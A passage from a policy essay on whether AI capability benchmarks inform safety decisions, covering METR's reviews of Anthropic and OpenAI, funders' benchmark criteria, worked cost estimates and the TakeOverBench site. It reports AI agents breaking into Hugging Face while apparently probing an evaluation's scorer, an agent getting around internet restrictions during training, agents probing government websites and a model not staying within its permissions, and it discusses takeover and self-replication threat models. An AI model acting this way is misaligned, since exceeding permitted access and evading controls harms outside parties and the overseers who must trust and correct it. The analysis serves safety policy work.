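The access has since deepened. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview staff for about 11 weeks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though companies give it access and free use of their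 models.

The fame of METR's time horizon may have made Anthropic more willing to open its files, because people would now take a favourable judgement from METR seriously. That fame also means a company can benefit from METR's reputation, especially if it is about to go public, as Anthropic was. It is somewhat reassuring that METR's conclusions were not particularly favourable.

### Decisions that followed tests and decisions that followed incidents

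The table lists some of the main decisions in which one might hope to see the effect of measurement.

| Date | Decision | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic strengthens protections against chemical and biological misuse | Its tests could not rule out a dangerous level of ability |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Competition and safeguards it could not build in time |
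| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| September 2026 | OpenAI classifies GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and limits access | Its assessment of the model's abilities |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models | Agents got around restrictions |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests |

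The Astra classification is the clearest case of a capability threshold taking effect. *Path to Astra* (2026) explained that the model was OpenAI's first to reach the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, a policy that matches safeguards to capabilities. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. OpenAI still launched Astra, but the version it sells to the public refuses advanced hacking requests.

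Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a bigger sacrifice. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. These tests measured behaviour, and a benchmark of general ability would not have revealed the problem.

Both decisions came after OpenAI learned in July that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The attack may have made OpenAI more willing to act on worrying test results, so the decisions can't be attributed to the tests alone.

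Incidents led to the pauses in training. For two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused training meant to prepare its latest models for release. It announced a broader pause in late September. The Press Trust of India traced the second pause to an agent that had got around internet restrictions during training on 20 September, while the Associated Press connected it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Both accounts describe events outside controlled tests.

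Testing also contributed to the Hugging Face attack, which began during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. A badly contained test can therefore do harm whether or not it speeds up AI.

Anthropic's change of policy shows how little a rising score can achieve by itself. In February 2026 METR more than doubled its estimate of the longest time horizon, to about 14.5 hours (corrected to about 12 in March). That same month Anthropic dropped its pledge, the most demanding part of its policy, as it was becoming more likely to apply. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

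None of the decisions in the table is known to have depended on a public benchmark. Those that followed tests were based on companies' own assessments, which can include public benchmarks but also draw on private tests and expert judgement. MMLU and MATH could hardly have played a part, since models already scored near the maximum on both before 2026.

### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

The best example in favour of public benchmarks still has an uncertain outcome. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic planned, by that point, to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happened inside its AI development.

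In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called it "plausible" that the company had exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) then agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Its best guess was that AI use accounted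 for about 80% of the speed-up. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra, by then at METR, as thinking that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had probably been passed.

METR looked at benchmark scores over time for Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones, and found that scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. Mowshowitz describes the change in terms of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. So benchmarks of general ability, some of them public, helped outsiders question a company's claim about its own threshold. But the finding covers only well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

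The public can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the removed information "could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the details were also commercially sensitive.

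McCandlish promised a report on the company's compliance with its policy, along with new security and safety measures. On 12 September, almost two months before METR published its reports, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, so the reports can't have prompted this. If Anthropic now adopts costly safeguards that it wasn't already planning, METR's credibility will have had a valuable effect. The promise of new measures is weaker evidence of METR's influence, because the company might have introduced them anyway.

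### Whether the prestige was worth having

The main objection to counting credibility as a benefit is that the benchmarks that earn their makers the most credibility are also likely to do the most to speed up AI, because companies make a benchmark famous by competing on it. Young safety researchers who see MMLU and GELU in Hendrycks's official biography may reasonably conclude that the way to become influential is to do work that capabilities researchers admire. If many follow, so many of the field's best people could be busy earning credibility that fewer are left to use it.

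People can also gain influence without benchmarks. The 2023 statement on extinction contained no benchmark results, and its authority came from the people who signed it. Redwood Research did not need a famous capability benchmark to publish an independent report on the Hugging Face attack alongside METR's. It is known for its work on controlling AI systems that might be untrustworthy.

A defender could fairly reply that these alternatives also depended on technical reputations, and that outsiders find benchmarks easier to recognise than most safety research. This makes the argument stronger for METR, whose measure reached governments and investors that few safety organisations had reached. The evidence is much weaker for Hendrycks, who already had GELU and several well-known safety papers. MMLU probably added to his standing without being necessary for the roles he later held.

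## Criteria for funding measurement that informs more than it accelerates

A funder has to decide whether to pay for a benchmark before anyone knows how developers will use it or whether its results will change a decision. But some features of a test affect whether it is more likely to inform decisions or to speed up capabilities, and a funder can ask about those in advance. Funders, builders and critics have raised at least seven questions worth asking.

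1. Would the result change the mind of an expert or an official? Open Philanthropy made this the aim of its 2023 request, because a score that both sides expect can't bring them closer together.
2. Could the ability being tested cause a catastrophe? Open Philanthropy required this in 2025, on the grounds that a test of hacking is better evidence of danger than a test of general coding skill.
3. Do developers already have a similar target? Owen Cotton-Barratt raised this when he defended the 2023 grants, since a benchmark that mostly replaces an equally good one speeds up very little.
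4. Will the builders release training problems or working environments? Developers trained models on MATH's practice problems, which the forecasters who used MATH mostly didn't need.
5. How much of the money will go into building a better agent? Open Philanthropy excluded projects with that main aim in 2023, and Oliver Habryka wanted any training runs to cost less than about $1 million.
6. Who owns the tasks, and who can see the answers? OpenAI's undisclosed ownership of most of FrontierMath gave it an advantage over its rivals and made outsiders trust the scores less.
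7. What will the builders publish, and when? Keeping tasks private makes them less useful to developers but also harder for sceptics to check.

People may not know what would change their minds. In the forum thread *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?*, one participant doubted that politicians and their staff could predict this well enough to give useful answers. A funder could instead ask several sceptics, before work on the benchmark starts, to write down how likely they think a catastrophe is and how likely they would think it after a high score and after a low one. If those estimates barely differ, the benchmark probably won't change their minds much. The answers would still be predictions, but the funder could check them later.

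People also disagree about whether existing tests influence decisions. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, which announced the 2025 request, claimed that nobody could draw a decision-relevant conclusion from tests like Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning engineering. Someone replying for the funder said that companies' safety policies and proposals for regulation already use such results, but that the tests need to be harder before anyone relies on them. This is a modest claim, since the reply didn't include an example of a decision that the results had changed.

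Relevance to catastrophe also needs a more precise definition, since almost any ability could contribute to one. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, recommends naming the harmful outcome, the person or group who would cause it, what they can already do without AI, and which obstacle the model would remove. In its biology example, one study found that non-experts who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the physical work. A test of writing procedures would have been relevant to bioweapons but missed the main obstacle for a novice.

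The Cooperative AI Foundation, another funder, asks benchmark builders to explain why they don't expect AI progress to saturate their scores quickly, and suggests a sliding scale of difficulty as one solution. This is sensible because a test that lasts one year gives observers half as much warning as one that lasts two, and once it saturates, somebody will build another target to replace it.

### Open Philanthropy's 2025 request

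Open Philanthropy's second call for benchmarks offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million and invited applications until 1 April 2025. Open Philanthropy particularly wanted tests of whether agents could do AI research, master unfamiliar situations while someone works against them, undermine human oversight, or carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. Applicants could propose other abilities if they explained why a catastrophe would require them. The 2023 call had covered anything with a large effect on the world, including ordinary office work.

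The tasks also had to be much harder. In 2023 the hardest ones had to take a typical expert at least a few hours, but the 2025 request called for tasks that challenge the world's best experts and take days or more. The purpose was to "rule in" risks, meaning that a high score should be strong evidence that a model could do serious harm. The request cites Luca Righetti, who worked at Open Philanthropy and complained that existing tests mostly rule risks out. According to him, a model that fails them is probably safe, but one that passes might not be dangerous.

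Grading on a continuous scale was one of the funder's three priorities in 2023 but only a bonus in 2025. In 2025 the funder also began requiring builders to keep a representative part of the test private and check whether models scored differently on the public part. Its stated reason was to detect models that had already seen the questions, but keeping tasks private also leaves developers with less material to train on.

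The 2025 request doesn't discuss whether the benchmarks themselves might speed up AI. In 2023 the funder had admitted that this was plausible and referred readers to Cotra's survey. The 2025 request comes closest when it lists "avoiding turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets" among the topics on which the funder wanted someone to write guidance. Otherwise it treats acceleration as a danger for the tests to detect, since an AI system that could do AI research might greatly speed up progress. A footnote adds that developers have strong economic reasons to improve this ability. They may therefore not need a benchmark to motivate them, but they would be eager to use a good one.

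Open Philanthropy also dropped its rule against projects whose main aim is a better agent. It invited research on how much a model gains from better prompts, agent programs and further training, and on which of these gives the best return. Evaluators need to know this to avoid underestimating a model, but a developer could use the same findings to decide what to improve next.

Open Philanthropy may have thought it had settled the matter in 2023, or that developers had so many private tests by 2025 that public ones no longer made much difference. Neither reason appears in the request. On balance, the new rules probably favoured safer benchmarks, because they moved money from tests of office work to tests of specific dangers and kept some tasks private. The main exception is tests of AI research.

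The request offers some evidence that the earlier grants informed people. The British and American government institutes that test AI used Cybench and a set of biology tasks called LAB-Bench to examine Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release. This shows that the results reached governments, but not that they changed anything.

Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now called, has since closed the call but left the criteria on its website. It also closed a separate call for work on AI governance in January 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* for that work explains that staff would spend more time looking for important gaps themselves. If the funder does the same with benchmarks, applicants and critics will have fewer published rules to examine.

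### Other funders' rules

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has a rule much like the one Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme (2023), a partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, excluded proposals that "increase safety primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. The programme had a planned budget of $20 million over two years, and NSF later announced $10.9 million in funding.

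The word "primarily" makes this weaker than a ban on raising capabilities. NSF also didn't require applicants to measure their method's effect on general capability. It returned proposals unread if they lacked any of four labelled parts, which covered the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and how the team would validate it. None of these parts had to address capabilities. A rule about how a project improves safety also hardly restricts benchmarks, because a benchmark doesn't improve a model by itself.

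Open Philanthropy supported two calls for proposals in 2023 with nearly opposite rules. In February it helped fund a programme that excluded safety gains resulting from general improvements in capability. In November it asked for tests on which more capable agents would score higher. The rules are consistent if the first call was meant to produce safer methods and the second to produce information.

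The Center for AI Safety tried to apply a similar rule to benchmarks. Its SafeBench competition offered $250,000 in prizes, funded by Schmidt Sciences, for benchmarks released between March 2024 and February 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *$250K in Prizes*, benchmarks "must clearly delineate safety and capabilities", so that they encourage progress in safety without also encouraging general progress. The announcement for an earlier version of the competition, the Center for AI Safety's *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*, had no such rule. Hendrycks and Christiano were going to judge that version, but it lost its funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

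SafeBench drew nearly 100 entries and awarded Cybench one of its three $50,000 first prizes. A more capable model should usually do better at Cybench's hacking puzzles, and Open Philanthropy had funded the benchmark under its capability call. The judges may have thought it satisfied the rule because it openly tested a dangerous ability and didn't present high scores as evidence of safety. But the AI Safety Newsletter's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* reports that the judges also considered the potential benefit of progress on each benchmark. Progress on Cybench means better hacking, which is beneficial only if it helps defenders more than attackers.

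A more recent funding call has no stated rule of this kind. Snorkel AI (2026), a company that supplies AI developers with data and training environments, launched a $3 million programme for open-source benchmarks in February 2026. The benchmarks it has supported include Agents' Last Exam, which has more than 1,500 professional tasks and is meant to reach 5,000, and OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 long computer tasks. Snorkel gives nearly the same reason for funding benchmarks as Open Philanthropy did in 2023, which is that AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure it on realistic work. Its July announcement doesn't mention that the benchmarks might speed up AI progress.

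| Call | Money | Rule about general capability | Rule about publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 2023 | $20 million planned | No safety gains that come mainly from better standard scores | Applicants must submit a data management plan |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | About $25 million on benchmarks | No projects mainly meant to build a better agent | None |
| SafeBench, 2024 | $250,000 in prizes | Tests must separate safety from capabilities | Public, with possible exceptions for dangerous abilities |
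| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | $200,000 to $5 million a grant | Preference for specific dangers over general skills | Some tasks stay private |
| Snorkel AI, 2026 | $3 million | None announced | Open source |

None of these published rules requires applicants to estimate how much their benchmark would speed up AI. Commercial programmes such as Snorkel's already pay for realistic agent benchmarks, so a safety funder that paid for another would probably add little for either developers or observers.

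### Two invented proposals

Suppose a funder receives two proposals. One is for a suite of 5,000 coding tasks that a program can grade, 4,000 of which would be released with solutions for training. The other is for a test of 25 tasks in which an agent helps a trained biologist fix failed experiments with a dangerous virus. Virologists would grade the results by hand and keep the tasks private.

The earlier formula, *T* × *S* × *P*, gives the expected acceleration in days. The value of the information can be estimated as *Q* × *p* × *B*, where *Q* is the chance that observers would otherwise lack comparable information. *p* is still the chance of a useful response and *B* its value, but *B* is now counted in days.

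The virology test could also do harm by giving people false reassurance. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a low score leads a developer to weaken its safeguards too soon, and that doing so is as harmful as losing 10 days. The expected harm is 0.5 days. For simplicity, the coding suite gets a zero here, since few people would treat a low coding score as proof of safety. All the numbers in the table are invented.

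| | Coding suite | Virology test |
|---|---|---|
| *T*, time saved in developing the ability | 60 days | 30 days |
| *S*, share of overall progress that depends on it | 20% | 1% |
| *P*, chance that developers would lack a similar target | 5% | 60% |
| Expected acceleration | 0.6 days | 0.18 days |
| Expected harm from false security | 0 days | 0.5 days |
| Information value needed to break even | 0.6 days | 0.68 days |
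| *Q*, chance that observers would lack similar information | 10% | 60% |
| *B*, value of a useful response | 50 days | 50 days |
| *p* needed to break even | 12% | 2.3% |

The two proposals need almost the same information value to break even, but the virology test can reach it much more easily because observers probably have no other source. It breaks even if its results have a 2.3% chance of leading to a useful response, which seems achievable given that Anthropic's own tests led it to strengthen its protections in 2025. The coding benchmark needs a 12% chance, which seems too much to expect from one more public coding benchmark.

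Most of the virology test's expected harm comes from creating a false sense of security. Without that harm, the test's expected benefits would equal its expected harms at a 0.6% chance of a useful response. A funder considering such a test should therefore worry less about acceleration than about whether the tasks cover the real obstacles and whether the builders tried hard enough to get the model's best performance.

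The case for funding the coding suite would be much stronger without its training set, and observers would lose almost no information. If omitting it reduced the time saved from 60 days to 20, the acceleration would fall to 0.2 days and the required chance of a useful response would fall to 4%.

If the coding suite were the first of its kind, the funding decision would be far more important but not much easier. If no good coding test existed, so that *P* was 50% and *Q* was 90%, the expected acceleration would be ten times larger, at 6 days, but the information would also be nine times more valuable. The suite would then need a 13% chance of a useful response instead of 12%. The funder should look for tests that would tell outsiders something developers already know from their private tests, because then *Q* is high and *P* is low.

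These results depend heavily on the value of a response. If a response is worth only 10 days, the coding suite needs a 60% chance of producing one and the virology test needs 11%. Someone who agrees with Nate Soares that there is little anyone can do about a bad result would reject both proposals.

### Where the criteria conflict

Realistic tasks with fine grading give observers the most information, but they are also the most useful to developers. The pass-or-fail scoring that Yu and colleagues criticise would help developers less, but would also give observers less information. The 2025 request gives a bonus to tasks that let an agent get feedback and try again, for example from an automatic grader. This reveals more of what an agent can do, but automatic feedback also makes a realistic task very nearly a training environment.

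One compromise is for an outside evaluator to keep the tasks and detailed scores private and publish only a summary for each released model. The public would still learn how well agents perform, but developers couldn't run the test on every intermediate version. Somebody would have to check the evaluator's work, though, and a company may not want to give an outsider the access needed for a fair test if it can't see the outsider's methods.

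Open Philanthropy put tests of AI's ability to do AI research at the top of its 2025 list. These tests create the greatest conflict between relevance to catastrophe and avoiding acceleration. A funder that wants the warning they could provide should probably be stricter about training sets and about keeping tasks private than it is with any other tests.

SafeBench's rule also conflicts with choosing benchmarks for their relevance to catastrophe. If the judges had enforced the rule using Ren and colleagues' capabilities correlation, they would probably have had to reject Cybench.

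Tests that developers can't easily use also tend to go out of date. If a test is private, expensive and graded by hand, nobody may run it on the next model. A funder that pays only to build such a test could end up with good information about models that nobody uses any more. It would do better to also set aside money for repeated runs.

### Reporting on existing benchmarks instead

A funder can also improve public information without paying for a new benchmark for AI developers to target. In *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, Otto (2026) announced a website that does this. The announcement was on behalf of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of existential risks.

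TakeOverBench collects scores on existing tests and relates them to the danger that AI systems could take control from people. Its creators started from a 2023 paper that listed nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, deception, persuasion, long-term planning and a model's ability to spread copies of itself. They reviewed dozens of public benchmarks, matched the best ones to these capabilities, and explained the limitations of each. They also wrote four takeover scenarios and linked each to the capabilities it would require.

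The website also shows how many months have passed since anyone updated each benchmark's results. When the site launched in January 2026, nobody had run RepliBench, which tests whether models can copy themselves, for almost a year. Running a neglected test like this on the latest models would be a cheap way to inform people, and developers would gain very little because the test already exists.

A commenter thought it quite likely that reckless companies would compete for high scores on TakeOverBench. PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory replied, in part, that many of the tests measure abilities that are dangerous but not worth much money, such as help with bioweapons. Companies already compete on the valuable ones, such as METR's time horizon. The team also pointed out that it hadn't created any of the tests, so a company could aim for them without its help.

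This last point is convincing about training material and targets but less so about rivalry, because a website that makes scores easier to compare could increase competition even if every score was already public. That seems unlikely to matter much here, since few companies would want to advertise that their model was closest to a takeover.

The team accepted that the benefits weren't obvious. They depend on whether better-informed researchers, officials and voters make it easier to agree on safety rules. In support, the team cited a rise in public awareness of existential risk from about 8% to 24%, though that doesn't show what benchmark scores contributed. The team was much more critical of organisations that worry about existential risk but create or fund benchmarks of economically valuable work. It thought developers were far more likely to optimise for these benchmarks, and saw only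 a weak case that they reduce risk.

TakeOverBench can't fully replace new measurement. It says that researchers have studied takeover scenarios very little, that nobody knows exactly how capable an AI system would have to be for each one, and that existing benchmarks might not detect when a takeover becomes possible. A website that combines scores from those benchmarks could look more precise than it is. The approach also depends on other people building good tests. Few existed for agents in 2023, but there were many more by 2026, so a funder could reasonably look for missing or outdated results before paying for another benchmark.
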